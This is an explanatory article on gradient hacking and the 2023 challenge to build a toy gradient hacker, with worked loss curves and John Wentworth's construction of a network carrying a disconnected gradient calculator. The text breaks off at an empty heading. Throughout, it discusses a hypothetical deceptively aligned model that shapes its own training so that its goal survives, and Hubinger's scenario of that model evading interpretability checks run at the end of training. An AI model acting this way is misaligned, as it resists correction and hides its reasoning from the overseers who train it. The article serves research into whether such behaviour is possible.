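# The 2023 challenge to construct a toy gradient hacker, and the constructions offered

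## What gradient hacking is, and why people tried to build it by hand

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical behaviour in which a machine-learning model influences how training changes it, so that some goal or habit of its own survives. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, popularised the term in 2019. Most of the early discussion took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI. It consisted almost entirely of written arguments about what a clever model might do and whether training would prevent it. By 2021 a few of the participants were trying to build a small working example by hand.

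### How training moves a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training runs the network on a set of examples, compares each output with a target, combines the errors into one number, the loss L, and adjusts θ to lower L. From here on, L is the mean squared difference between outputs and targets. For example, an output of 3 with a target of 1 contributes (3 − 1)² = 4 to the average.

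Large networks have billions of parameters, but a network with one is enough to show the movement. If its loss is L(θ) = 3θ⁴ − 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32, the loss curve has a shallow valley at θ = −1, a deep one at θ = 2, and a hump between them at θ = 0.

| θ | Loss | Slope | Where training ends up from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 64 | −96 | −1 |
| −1 | 27 | 0 | stays at −1 |
| −0.5 | 29.7 | 7.5 | −1 |
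| 0 | 32 | 0 | stays at 0, if nothing disturbs it |
| 1 | 19 | −24 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | stays at 2 |
| 3 | 59 | 144 | 2 |

When there is more than one parameter, each has its own slope, measured with the others held fixed, and the list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. At θ = 1 the slope is −24, so a multiplier (the learning rate) of 0.01 moves the parameter to 1.24 and lowers the loss from 19 to about 13. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously with velocity θ′ = −∇L(θ). It is easier to reason about because the parameters cannot jump over anything. The last column of the table assumes gradient flow.

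The bottom of the deep valley is the global minimum, because no setting has a lower loss. The setting θ = −1 is only a local minimum. Its loss of 27 is lower than the loss at nearby settings but far higher than the global minimum's loss of 0. Even so, a network that starts anywhere to the left of the hump slides to θ = −1 and stays there. If it is nudged to −0.9, the slope becomes about +3, which pushes it back. The slope is also zero at the top of the hump, but there the smallest nudge sends the network into one valley or the other.

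Adding a second parameter φ that contributes φ² to the loss turns the hump into something like a mountain pass, where the ground rises along φ and falls along θ. The top of the pass is a saddle point, a setting where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. So a zero gradient is not enough to make a setting last.

### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger's worry starts with a network that has learned to pursue a goal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained that a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself does optimization, meaning roughly that it searches among options for the one that best serves some objective. Its mesa-objective is the objective it actually pursues, which may differ from the loss. (Mesa is Greek for "below", the counterpart of meta.) These terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper Hubinger wrote with colleagues. The dangerous case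 is the deceptively aligned model, whose objective differs from the loss but which performs well in training because training would otherwise change it.

A footnote in that paper suggested that such a model might bias its own training, for example by making itself more likely to break if its objective changed. Hubinger named the idea in a short post, *Gradient hacking* (October 2019), and illustrated it with a scenario. Some developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, but the tools are expensive, so they plan to run them only once, at the end of training. A deceptive model that knows this could steer its training towards a later version that behaves the same way, perhaps out of hard-coded habit, without the reasoning that would give it away.

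A model could influence its own training through its outputs, without breaking into the computer that trains it. When a commenter asked whether it needs the ability to change its own weights, Hubinger said it does not. The loss at any setting of the parameters depends on what the network outputs at that setting, so a network whose behavior changes when its parameters shift slightly is already shaping its own loss curve. Adam Shimi, who reviewed Hubinger's post and was working with him on the problem, called this insight fundamental and easy to miss, and thought the post should have stressed it more.

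Hubinger first illustrated the mechanism with a model that checks whether its objective still satisfies some criterion and fails badly if it does not. He granted that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the model were actually failing because of it, but "the trick is never to actually get there". He argued that gradient descent would never change the objective, because any change to it, with the other parameters held fixed, would lead to failure.

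### Why the self-check fails

A smooth curve cannot rise to first order in both directions from a point, as the self-check was supposed to make the loss do. The slope of L at θ is the value that (L(θ + h) − L(θ))/h approaches as h shrinks to zero, and on a smooth curve that value is the same whether h is positive or negative. So if a tiny increase in θ raises the loss, an equally tiny decrease must lower it by about the same amount. A smooth curve can rise on both sides of a point only if its slope there is zero, as at the bottom of a valley. A penalty of that shape therefore contributes nothing to the gradient at the value of θ it was meant to protect.

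The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one parameter θ encodes the model's objective and currently equals 1, and the loss near there is 10 − 2(θ − 1), so raising θ lowers the loss. The self-check adds a penalty of 100 when θ is more than 0.01 away from 1. The loss is 9.998 at θ = 1.001 and 10.002 at θ = 0.999, so the slope is −2, the same as it would be without the check. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step therefore raises θ by 0.002. After five steps θ is 1.010, and the sixth step triggers the penalty and raises the loss to about 110. The slope is still −2 there because the penalty is constant, so θ keeps rising.

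LessWrong user ojorgensen published the two-sided argument on 20 December 2022, according to LessWrong's *Gradient Hacking* page. A footnote to the post says that Hubinger had written in a November 2022 email that he no longer endorsed the self-check example. The post recommends exploring another of his suggestions, a model that writes itself commitments and then follows them.

Networks consist of continuous functions, so a realistic check would have a steep ramp where the toy version has a jump, and training does respond to a ramp. Richard Ngo worked through this case in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021). If the threshold is sharp, the parameter drifts across it, bounces back and crosses again, until something else in the network changes. If the model fails a little more for each bit of change, the parameter settles where the added loss from failing balances the gain from changing, and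 the model goes on failing in small ways. In both cases the failures increase the model's loss, so training pushes toward weakening either the model's tendency to fail in response to the change or its ability to detect the change.

The toy example shows how little such a check may achieve. We can replace the threshold with a gradual penalty of 50(θ − r)², where r is the model's stored record of what its objective used to be, initially 1. If r were fixed, θ would settle at 1.02. But r is a number inside the network, so gradient flow changes it too. The gap between θ and r grows to 0.01 and stays there, and from then on both climb at speed 1. Without the check, θ would climb at speed 2, so the check only halves the rate at which the objective drifts.

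The loophole is that common network components are not perfectly smooth. ReLU, the most widely used activation function, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so it has a corner at zero. With corners, a network can form the penalty 3|θ − r|, which raises the loss on both sides of r steeply enough to overcome the slope of −2. If r is fixed, θ stays at exactly 1. If r is trainable, θ and r increase together at speed 1, as before.

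Ngo's post includes a reply from Hubinger, who expected a deceptive model to have close to perfect loss. The loss would then not push against the model's objective, and the model would only have to resist random drift, for which a gradual penalty "just straightforwardly works". In the toy example, this means deleting the −2(θ − 1) term. Hubinger is then right if r is fixed, because if θ drifts to 1.01, it returns to 1. If r is trainable, θ and r meet halfway, at 1.005, and stay there. Ngo doubted that the case mattered much, since developers can always set harder tasks and no model scores perfectly on the real world. That seems the stronger objection, although it depends on how future systems are trained.

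The one experiment in the 2019 discussion also counted against the idea. A commenter recalled training a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to misread one digit as another (a 3 as an 8, or something similar) while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. They hoped the mistake would survive further training on correct labels, but that training fixed it. The commenter said they had not tried very hard.

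### Millidge's failed attempts

Beren Millidge made the most general case against gradient hacking in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, which the AI company Conjecture published on 24 January 2023. He reported that he had spent a fair while trying to build small gradient hackers by hand and had not managed it. He concluded that a gradient hacker probably cannot form or last for long under an ideal form of gradient descent, with ordinary supervised training on a fixed source of data. He attributed this to five properties of gradient descent.

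1. It is simultaneous. Training computes the sensitivity of the loss to every parameter and updates them all, so a hacker that has any smooth connection to the output cannot shield its own machinery.
2. It is maximal. Each update follows the steepest way down. A genetic algorithm, which keeps any variant that scores better, leaves room for one part of a network to do harm while another part makes up for it; steepest descent corrects both.
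3. It is stateless. Plain gradient descent has no memory of earlier losses, so a model cannot bargain by accepting a worse loss now for a better one later.
4. It is first-order. It uses slopes only and ignores how changes to different parameters interact. A tripwire that punishes such a combination has no deterrent effect: training sets it off and then removes the consequences.
5. It is infinitesimal. A cliff a short distance away does not alter the slope here.

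The last two defeat the self-check. They also show the difference between what a model might know and what training uses. Ngo's later definition, in *Gradient hacking* (2022), starts with a model that has knowledge about possible courses of training, which the training algorithm doesn't use. A model might well know about the cliff, but that knowledge affects the gradient only if it changes the output at settings immediately next to the current one.

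Millidge also argued that if a hacker H made another part X of the network give wrong answers, gradient descent would simultaneously damage H's internal workings, scramble its inputs, weaken its connection to X, make X less responsive to H, and reduce X's influence on the output. He listed ways that real training departs from this ideal. Developers often cap the size of updates, which could slow the correction of a hacker with very large weights. They average over small batches of examples, so benefit on one example might offset harm on another. Some regions of the loss surface are so flat that training takes a very long time to leave them, and some architectures contain components designed to block gradients. Reinforcement learning would give a hacker another route, because a model's outputs affect its future training data.

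He wrote that his failures might reflect his being "insufficiently creative or thoughtful" rather than the difficulty of the problem. The argument from the five properties also has a gap. Gradient flow on the two-valley curve has all five, yet it leaves a network at θ = −1 indefinitely with a loss of 27, even though a loss of 0 is possible. Millidge's claim that everything that can be optimized will be optimized holds only for improvements that training can reach by going downhill. His properties make it very hard to protect one piece of a network from a slope, but they do not show that every setting with avoidable loss has a slope.

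### What a hand-built example could settle

Shimi's review had already identified the missing piece. Even if a model protects its objective by failing at one training step, he asked, what ensures that the step does not slightly weaken that protection? He thought lasting gradient hacking needed "some sort of fixed point or self correcting mechanism", and he considered working out its requirements the most important research question on the subject. Verbal arguments are a poor way to answer his question, because "the model would notice" and "training would remove that" each describe thousands of parameters changing at once, and both can sound right.

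When a network is small and every number in it is written down, anyone can compute its gradient, push its parameters slightly off their values, and follow where they go. A single network that returned to a setting with avoidable loss, and whose own computations included the gradient, would show that a gradient hacker is possible, however many earlier attempts had failed. Only a proof could show that it is impossible. Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarised an online discussion at EleutherAI, an open research collective, that had produced neither a good example nor a proof.

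Shimi separated the question of how a model could hack its gradient from the question of how training could produce a model that does. A successful example with hand-picked parameters would address only the first question. No one in the debate had produced even that by March 2023, when Thomas Larsen and Thomas Kwa published their *Challenge* (2023), which invited readers to construct a gradient hacker under stated conditions or prove that none can exist.

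## The challenge and its three conditions

Larsen and Kwa posted the *Challenge* on 9 March 2023. They called it a "relatively clean subproblem" that they had come across a few months earlier while thinking about gradient hacking.

Kwa was then working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, where he stayed from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March. He described this period in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written dialogue with the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon. He was in a small team that Nate Soares loosely mentored. Larsen joined it around January 2023 from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team first tried to characterise the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.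 Peter Barnett, another member, recalled that they had thought of eventually writing something like *Risks from Learned Optimization* on that subject.

The dialogue does not discuss the challenge, but a comment under it dated 3 October 2023 links to the challenge post. The dates suggest that the problem came out of the team's work, or at least the same conversations. Kwa recalled that the team would take up a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to months. He also complained that the project produced too few concrete problems, though this one can be stated in a few lines of mathematics.

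### The setup

The network takes a list of d numbers, x, and outputs a single number. It has w trainable parameters, θ, and unlike an ordinary network, it also receives them as input. Its output is therefore f(x, θ), and each parameter both multiplies the numbers passing along some connection and is itself one of the numbers passing through the network. The network must be feedforward, which means that numbers travel from input to output without looping back.

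Training uses a fixed dataset D of n examples, each an input x⁽ⁱ⁾ with a target y⁽ⁱ⁾. The loss is the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(x⁽ⁱ⁾, θ) − y⁽ⁱ⁾)²,

and the parameters follow gradient flow, θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)).

Larsen and Kwa allow weight sharing, in which several connections use the same trainable parameter. Image-recognition networks routinely do this when they apply one small filter at every position in a picture. The challenge requires either weight sharing or some fixed weights that training cannot change, because the network takes its own parameters as input and so has more first-layer connections than parameters. For example, a network with 10 parameters and 2 ordinary inputs must read 12 numbers, which takes 12 connections even if a single unit reads them all. Raising the number of parameters to 12 does not help, because the network must then read 14 numbers. In general,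 with w parameters and d ordinary inputs, the first layer needs at least w + d connections, and a fully connected first layer of m units needs m(w + d).

An invented network with one parameter, a, shows how this works. A single unit reads x and a, multiplies each of them by a, and adds the results:

f(x, a) = a·x + a·a.

The network has two connections and one parameter. The dataset has two examples, with a target of 15 when x = 2 and a target of 3 when x = −2.

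| a | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.21 | 8.61 | 125.11 | −2.24 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 | 125 | 0 |
| −1.9 | −0.19 | 7.41 | 125.09 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 128 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient includes the effects of both of the parameter's roles. When a increases slightly, the output changes at the rate x + 2a, where x + a comes from the two connections getting stronger and the other a comes from the second connection carrying a larger number. The loss is a⁴ − 14a² − 24a + 117, and its gradient is 4(a + 2)(a + 1)(a − 3). This curve also has two valleys, one at a = −2 and a much deeper one at a = 3.

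### The conditions

The definition covers a network architecture f, a parameter setting θ_g and a dataset D taken together, so whoever builds a gradient hacker may choose the task as well as the network. The three of them form a gradient hacker if:

- **Condition 1:** some other setting has a lower loss, so that L(θ) < L(θ_g) for some θ.
- **Condition 2:** there is a distance ε > 0 such that, for every starting point θ₀ closer than ε to θ_g,
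  - **2a:** training converges to θ_g, and
  - **2b:** some of the network's activations, averaged over the examples in D, equal the gradient ∇L(θ₀).

The one-parameter network meets conditions 1 and 2a at a = −2, where its loss is 125, although the loss at a = 3 is 0. If training starts anywhere between −2.9 and −1.1, the parameter converges to −2. Yet the network is a single unit that adds two products, and nothing in it resembles scheming.

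Condition 1 sets no minimum for how much worse θ_g has to be, so a loss of 0.001 where 0 is possible would do. It also does not require the network to misbehave in any chosen way, only to perform worse than it could.

### Why θ_g must be a strict local minimum

Gradient flow never raises the loss. The parameters θ move with velocity θ′ = −∇L, so the loss changes at the rate ∇L · θ′ = −‖∇L‖². The loss therefore falls unless the gradient is zero, in which case the parameters do not move.

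Under condition 2a, training from any point θ₁ within ε of θ_g, other than θ_g itself, carries the network to θ_g. The parameters must therefore move, so the gradient at θ₁ is not zero. The loss starts falling at once and never rises again, and it approaches L(θ_g) as the parameters approach θ_g, so L(θ₁) is greater than L(θ_g). Because this holds for every such θ₁, θ_g is a strict local minimum, and no other point within ε of it has zero gradient.

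A saddle point fails this test because some nearby settings have lower loss. It is also not enough that training fails to leave a setting. The word "strict" also excludes a parameter that does not affect the loss.

Suppose we give the one-parameter network a second trainable parameter b, which feeds a unit that does not affect the output. The loss does not depend on b, so the gradient with respect to b is always zero. If θ_g is a = −2, b = 0 and we push the network to a = −2.1, b = 0.3, training brings a back to −2 but leaves b at 0.3. The network's outputs have fully recovered, but its parameters have not returned to θ_g, so condition 2a fails. In the comments on the *Challenge*, abhayesian raised this objection to one of the constructions.

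Several parameters can also change together without changing the loss, even when changing any one of them alone would change it. Suppose an ordinary ReLU network, which does not read its own weights, has a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For positive x, the unit contributes 3 × 2x = 6x to the output. It contributes the same amount if the weights are 4 and 1.5, or any other positive pair whose product is 6. Each setting of such a network therefore lies on a curve of settings with equal loss, and none of them is a strict minimum. Weight sharing can break this pattern, because the two weights may no longer be free to change separately. Reading the weights as inputs can also break it, because changing them then alters what the network computes. Anyone who proposes a gradient hacker has to check that at least one of these features does break the pattern in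 their network.

### Whether every strict minimum will do

The derivation shows that condition 2a implies a strict minimum, but the converse does not always hold. *From Combinatorics to Geometry* (2023), a paper on diffusion in networks, warns that the relation between stability and minimality is subtle and that standard references contain mistakes about it. The diffusion system in that paper has continuous sets of resting points. Each is stable in that a small push moves the system only slightly, but the system does not return to where it was, much as b stayed at 0.3.

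*On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) works out which kinds of minimum attract gradient flow. One of its examples is a function of a single variable x, symmetric about 0, whose slope for positive x is e^(−1/x²) · (1 + sin(1/x²)). This slope is never negative, so the function rises as x moves away from 0, and 0 is a strict minimum. But the slope is zero wherever the sine equals −1, which happens at x ≈ 0.46, 0.30, 0.24 and infinitely many points closer to 0. Training that starts at x = 0.4 moves towards 0.30 and gets no further. However close to 0 training starts, there is a flat point in between, so condition 2a fails even though 0 is a strict minimum.

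This cannot happen if the loss is analytic near the minimum, meaning that it has derivatives of every order and agrees with its Taylor series around each point. Absil and Kurdyka showed that for such functions a strict local minimum always attracts gradient flow from everywhere close by. They relied on an inequality due to the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Near a point z, an analytic function f satisfies

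‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c · |f(x) − f(z)|^ρ

for some constants c > 0 and ρ < 1. If z is a strict minimum, then f(x) differs from f(z) at every other nearby point, so the right-hand side is positive and the gradient cannot be zero there. That removes the steps. The inequality also bounds the length of the path that gradient flow takes. A path that starts close to z, where the loss is only slightly above the minimum, has to be short, so it cannot wander out of the neighbourhood. It has to settle at a zero-gradient point, and z is the only one available.

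We can check the inequality on the one-parameter network. At a small distance h from a = −2, the loss is about 125 + 10h² and the gradient has magnitude about 20h. The gradient is therefore about 6.3 times the square root of the excess loss, so ρ is one half. The distance shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−20t).

Absil and Kurdyka's result covers most small constructions, because sums, products, tanh units and sigmoid units are all analytic, and so is any loss built from a finite number of them. ReLU is not analytic at its corner, but the result only needs the loss to be analytic in a neighbourhood of the minimum, and a ReLU network's loss is a polynomial in its parameters wherever no unit sits exactly at its corner on any training example. A construction that places θ_g on a corner needs its own argument and a rule for what the gradient is there.

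Conditions 1 and 2a together effectively describe an ordinary strict local minimum that is not the global one, so only condition 2b can set a gradient hacker in this sense apart from other such minima.

### Gao's three routes

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021), Leo Gao had already argued that the loss surface of the whole network is the same at every step of training, and that the parameters only select a point on it. This differs from the common picture of an agent inside a network reshaping the loss surface to protect itself. In the one-parameter example, the choice of network and data fixes the curve a⁴ − 14a² − 24a + 117. Starting at −2.1 or at 4 only determines which valley the network ends up in.

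Gao thought the usual picture was partly right. Holding the agent's own parameters fixed gives a slice of the full loss surface over all the other parameters, and different agents give different slices. Gao had hoped to handcraft a network whose agent parameters stayed stable while their slice steered the rest of the network towards the agent's goal. Gao found it difficult to keep them stable, at least in any architecture not contrived for the purpose. Training changes those parameters too, and Gao expected them to drift in whatever direction made the agent's demands easier to meet. Condition 2a builds this difficulty into the challenge by requiring every parameter to return.

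From the fixed surface Gao derived three ways in which gradient hacking could work.

| Route | What happens | Gao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Training settles at a local minimum that also serves the agent's goal | A model that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and does something extremely dangerous the other 1%, at a loss of 0.1, when a loss of 0 is possible elsewhere |
| Nonconvergent | Some flaw in the optimizer keeps the network away from any local minimum | Rounding errors that make the computed gradient wrong; a badly behaved loss surface; training that stops early |
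| Nonstationary | The loss itself changes during training because the model affects its own data | A model whose jokes people repost online, where developers collect them as training data for the same model |

The rules of the challenge allow only the convergent route. The dataset is fixed, so the loss function cannot change during training. Gradient flow is exact and continuous, so the network cannot exploit rounding errors or a badly chosen step size. Condition 2a requires the network to reach one particular point.

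Condition 1 narrows this further by excluding global minima, which Gao pointed out can also be dangerous. For example, a network might classify handwritten digits perfectly but also check each input for the solution to RSA-2048, an unsolved factoring puzzle, and produce a plan to turn the universe into paperclips if it finds one. Its loss on the digits would be as low as possible, so the challenge does not count it. The challenge is broader in another respect, because Gao wanted a local minimum that serves some goal of the agent's, while Larsen and Kwa mention no goal in their conditions and use condition 2b instead.

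### What condition 2b requires

Larsen and Kwa explained condition 2b with the intuition that a gradient hacker "knows where it wants to go" and then decides what to output so that the gradient takes it there. A network that works backwards from a desired gradient to an output must have some representation of the gradient. The condition is a test for that representation that anyone can check with arithmetic. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so the network needs w activations, one to match each entry.

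The activations have to match the gradient exactly. Half the gradient would fail, and so would the gradient with its sign reversed, although either would carry the same information. A footnote calls this "a bit strict" and explains that the alternative was to list all the ways in which something could be equivalent to the gradient.

The match also has to hold at every starting point within ε of θ_g. The gradient at θ_g is zero, so if the match only had to hold there, any units that always output zero would satisfy the condition. The one-parameter network's activations are its two inputs, x and a, and its output, which average 0, a and a² over the two examples. At a = −2 the average of x happens to equal the gradient, since both are 0. At a = −2.1 the averages are 0, −2.1 and 4.41, while the gradient is −2.24, so none of them matches and the network fails condition 2b.

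The condition is hard to satisfy partly because the network receives one input at a time and never receives the target, while the gradient depends on all the inputs and targets. The missing information must therefore already be inside the network. This is possible in principle for the invented example, because the gradient depends only on a once we fix the dataset. A part of the network that computed 4a³ − 28a − 24 from a would give the correct gradient for any x, and the coefficients would summarize the data.

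The other difficulty is that the gradient covers every parameter in the network, including any that the gradient calculation itself uses. Suppose we store the number 28 in a new trainable parameter b. If b has no effect on the output, its gradient entry is always zero and easy to match, but b is then a free parameter and condition 2a fails. If b does affect the output, the loss is a different function, and both the location of the minimum and the formula for the gradient may change. The gradient calculator needs numbers to work with, but condition 2a forbids any trainable number that doesn't affect the loss. This is the main obstacle in the problem, and each construction has to get around it.

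### The harder versions

Larsen and Kwa listed some more ambitious problems in case gradient hackers turned out to exist. One was to characterise the set of all gradient hackers, or at least to show that they all share some property. The derivation from condition 2a already supplies one such property, since each gradient hacker must sit at a strict local minimum with no other resting point nearby. An interesting answer would have to address how the gradient calculator and the rest of the network fit together.

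Another was to construct gradient hackers with arbitrarily many examples, inputs, parameters and layers. This matters because a tiny example might not work at larger sizes. A zero-gradient point is a minimum only if the loss does not fall in any direction, and every extra parameter adds a direction in which it might fall. For this reason, Gao thought that bad local minima would be rare in large networks and that training was unlikely to get stuck in one, but admitted to having no rigorous argument. Rarity is less of a problem for someone who chooses the network, the data and θ_g by hand, but it would matter a great deal to whether training could reach such a setting unaided.

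The remaining variations change what the activations must equal. At a = −2.1, the one-parameter network's gradient is −2.24, the average of 65.08 on the example x = 2 and −69.56 on x = −2.

| Version | Value needed when x = 2 | Value needed when x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original condition 2b | any two values that average −2.24 | |
| Full gradient on every input | −2.24 | −2.24 |
| Gradient for that input alone | 65.08 | −69.56 |

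A calculator that uses only a, like the polynomial above, gives the full gradient on every input, so this variation need not be harder than the original. Computing the gradient for each input separately is a different task, because that gradient, 2(f(x, a) − y)(x + 2a), depends on the target y. The network would have to compute y from x, for example with the rule y = 3x + 9, which gives 15 and 3. At a = −2 it would then compute both correct answers internally while outputting 0 and 8. If any trainable connection led from those answers to the output, training could lower the loss by strengthening it.

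As stated in the original post, condition 2b is satisfied if the right activations exist anywhere in the network, even if they do not affect its output. The intuition behind the condition, however, was about a network that uses the gradient to choose its output. John Wentworth's reply exploited this gap, and Larsen responded by narrowing the rule about architectures.

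## A local minimum with a separate gradient calculator

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the highest-rated reply to the *Challenge*. He thought the definition was easiest to satisfy in two steps. The designer first picks a network and training data that produce a local minimum other than the global one, and then inserts an extra layer that estimates the gradient but isn't connected to the output. The local minimum satisfies conditions 1 and 2a, and the extra layer independently satisfies condition 2b.

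### A worked example

Wentworth gave no numbers, so the network here is an invented one that follows his recipe. It has one trainable parameter θ, the target is 0 on every training example, and the output is

f(θ) = θ³ − 3θ + 3.

Two units are enough to compute this. The first multiplies θ by itself and subtracts 3, and the second multiplies the result by θ and adds 3. At θ = 1.1 the first unit gives 1.21 − 3 = −1.79 and the second gives −1.969 + 3 = 1.031. The parameter is therefore an input to the network and the weight on both connections, as the challenge requires. Training cannot change the constants −3 and 3. The network ignores its ordinary input x, so the examples can have any inputs.

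Because the target is 0, the loss is the square of the output.

| θ | Output | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | −18 |
| 0.9 | 1.029 | 1.059 | −1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.031 | 1.063 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 90 |

The setting to protect is θ_g = 1. Changing θ_g by h from there makes the output 1 + 3h² + h³ = 1 + h²(3 + h). The added term is positive for any h above −3 except 0, so every other θ_g above −2 gives a larger output and a larger loss. The output falls to 0 at θ_g ≈ −2.10, but a network that starts near 1 would have to pass through a loss of 25 at θ_g = −1 to get there.

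The gradient is twice the output times the slope of the output, 2(θ³ − 3θ + 3)(3θ² − 3). Multiplied out, it is

6θ⁵ − 24θ³ + 18θ² + 18θ − 18.

A chain of five more units can compute this polynomial. Each unit after the first multiplies the previous unit's value by θ and adds a fixed number.

| Unit | Calculation | Value at θ = 1.1 | Value at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × θ | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | θ × (unit 1) − 24 | −16.74 | −19.14 |
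| 3 | θ × (unit 2) + 18 | −0.414 | 0.774 |
| 4 | θ × (unit 3) + 18 | 17.545 | 18.697 |
| 5 | θ × (unit 4) − 18 | 1.299 | −1.173 |

The fifth unit matches the gradient in the first table. It feeds nothing, and the other four feed only units in the chain, so the five don't change the network's output. Wentworth described a single layer, but spreading the calculation over several doesn't affect the argument.

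All three conditions hold:

- **Condition 1:** the loss is 1 at θ = 1 and 0 near θ = −2.10.
- **Condition 2a:** training converges to 1 from every starting point above −1, so any ε up to 2 will do. Close to 1 the gradient is about 12 times the distance, which makes that distance shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−12t).
- **Condition 2b:** the fifth unit equals the gradient at every θ. Its value does not depend on x, so averaging over the examples changes nothing.

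The example satisfies both of the harder variations on condition 2b. On every input, the fifth unit gives both the full gradient and the gradient for that input alone, because all the examples have the same target and output.

The last unit of the calculator cannot be a ReLU, because a ReLU's activation is never negative and the gradient here is negative just below θ = 1 and positive just above it. In any network that meets condition 2a, every entry of the gradient must take both signs near θ_g. If one entry were never negative there, the loss could not rise as that parameter decreased, and θ_g would not be a strict minimum. So a gradient hacker needs some activations that can take both signs, such as a linear unit's, which equals its weighted input.

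### More parameters

The same recipe works at any size. We can take ten copies of the parameter, θ₁ to θ₁₀, and ten training examples, where example i has a 1 in the i-th input position and 0 in the others. The network multiplies each input xᵢ by θᵢ³ − 3θᵢ + 3 and adds up the results, so each example tests one parameter. With every target equal to 0, the loss is

L = (1/10) Σᵢ (θᵢ³ − 3θᵢ + 3)².

Each parameter moves independently of the others. When all ten equal 1, the loss is 1, and this is a strict local minimum because each term of the sum is at its own strict local minimum. Ten copies of the five-unit chain, each with its result divided by 10, compute the ten entries of the gradient. Raising θ₄ to 1.1 changes the fourth entry to 0.13 and leaves the others at 0.

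The construction does not depend on the number ten. Repeating examples increases n, adding ignored inputs increases d, and adding units that pass a number along unchanged makes the network deeper. If fixed weights are allowed, this would satisfy Larsen and Kwa's request, as originally worded, for gradient hackers with arbitrarily many examples, inputs, parameters and layers.

The calculator also works when the loss has no simple formula. Training software computes gradients as a finite sequence of additions, multiplications and slopes of activation functions. A designer can build that sequence into the network by hand as extra units, with the training inputs and targets stored in fixed weights. Ordinary units add weighted inputs and do not multiply two activations together, but units that square their input make this possible, since 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b². Given enough fixed weights, a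 designer can attach a calculator to any attracting local minimum in a network built from smooth activation functions. Condition 2b was meant to be the demanding part of the definition, but this method makes it routine to satisfy.

### The calculator's own weights

The construction depends on the calculator's weights being fixed. If they are trainable, they are free parameters that training does not restore after a push, which is the objection abhayesian raised.

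The calculator contains five numbers besides θ: 6, −24, 18, 18 and −18. To see how much goes wrong, suppose the last is a trainable parameter c, and training starts from θ = 1.1 and c = −17.5 instead of θ = 1 and c = −18.

| | θ | c | Gradient for θ | Calculator's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to protect | 1 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| After the push | 1.1 | −17.5 | 1.299 | 1.799 |
| After training | 1 | −17.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

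Training restores θ but leaves c where the push moved it, so condition 2a fails. Condition 2b also fails, because it must hold at every nearby starting point and the calculator is already off by 0.5 when training begins. With all five numbers trainable, any combination in which θ = 1 is a stationary point.

The multiplications by θ do not cause this trouble, because they use the same parameter as the main branch of the network, and the loss holds that parameter at 1. Weight sharing can therefore protect part of a calculator, as long as the rest of the network already needs the same parameter values.

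Wentworth accepted the objection and answered, "Could hardcode them, so those parameters aren't free to vary at all." Hardcoding a weight means writing its value into the architecture, so it is no longer one of the trainable parameters θ. Condition 2a only considers pushes to θ, so none of those pushes can change a hardcoded weight. Wentworth was replying to abhayesian, since the answer appears directly beneath the free-parameter objection on LessWrong's page *All of abhayesian's Comments + Replies*. Larsen had criticised the proposal separately.

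In the polynomial example, the +3 in the main branch must be hardcoded too. If it were a trainable parameter, its gradient at θ_g would be twice the output, or 2. Training would lower it from 3, and the output would fall to 0 without θ moving. The bad local minimum therefore exists only because the 3 is fixed. This is a weakness of the polynomial, not of Wentworth's recipe. The earlier one-parameter network, f(x, a) = a·x + a·a, has a strict local minimum at a = −2 without any fixed numbers. In that network, only the calculator for 4a³ − 28a − 24 would need fixed numbers.

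### Whether it meets the original wording

The *Challenge* calls for a feedforward network that reads in its own weights. It defines θ as the network's trainable parameters but does not require every weight to be trainable. Developers often freeze some of a network's weights while training the others, so networks with fixed weights are common. The hardcoded example meets the literal requirements because it has no loops, reads its one trainable parameter and shares it between several connections.

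There are two arguments against this reading. One is that Larsen and Kwa write that some weight sharing is necessary. Fixed weights would work in place of sharing, so they were evidently not considering fixed weights. But the remark explains why they permit sharing and does not rule out anything else.

The other argument is about whether the five extra units count as part of the network. Condition 2b requires "internal structure" of f that computes the gradient, but f is the same mathematical function with or without them. An optimising compiler would delete these units because nothing uses their results. If only units that can affect the output belong to f, the example fails condition 2b. However, the post defines f as the network's architecture and allows any subset of the activations to match the gradient, which favours counting the extra units.

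The hardcoded version therefore arguably passes, but it doesn't use the gradient to choose its output, as the intuition behind condition 2b requires. The shape of the loss curve brings θ back to 1, and the calculator, though accurate, has no effect on this. Starting from θ = 1.1, the parameter follows the same path at the same speed if we delete the calculator, reverse the sign of its result or replace it with random numbers.

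### Larsen's amended rule

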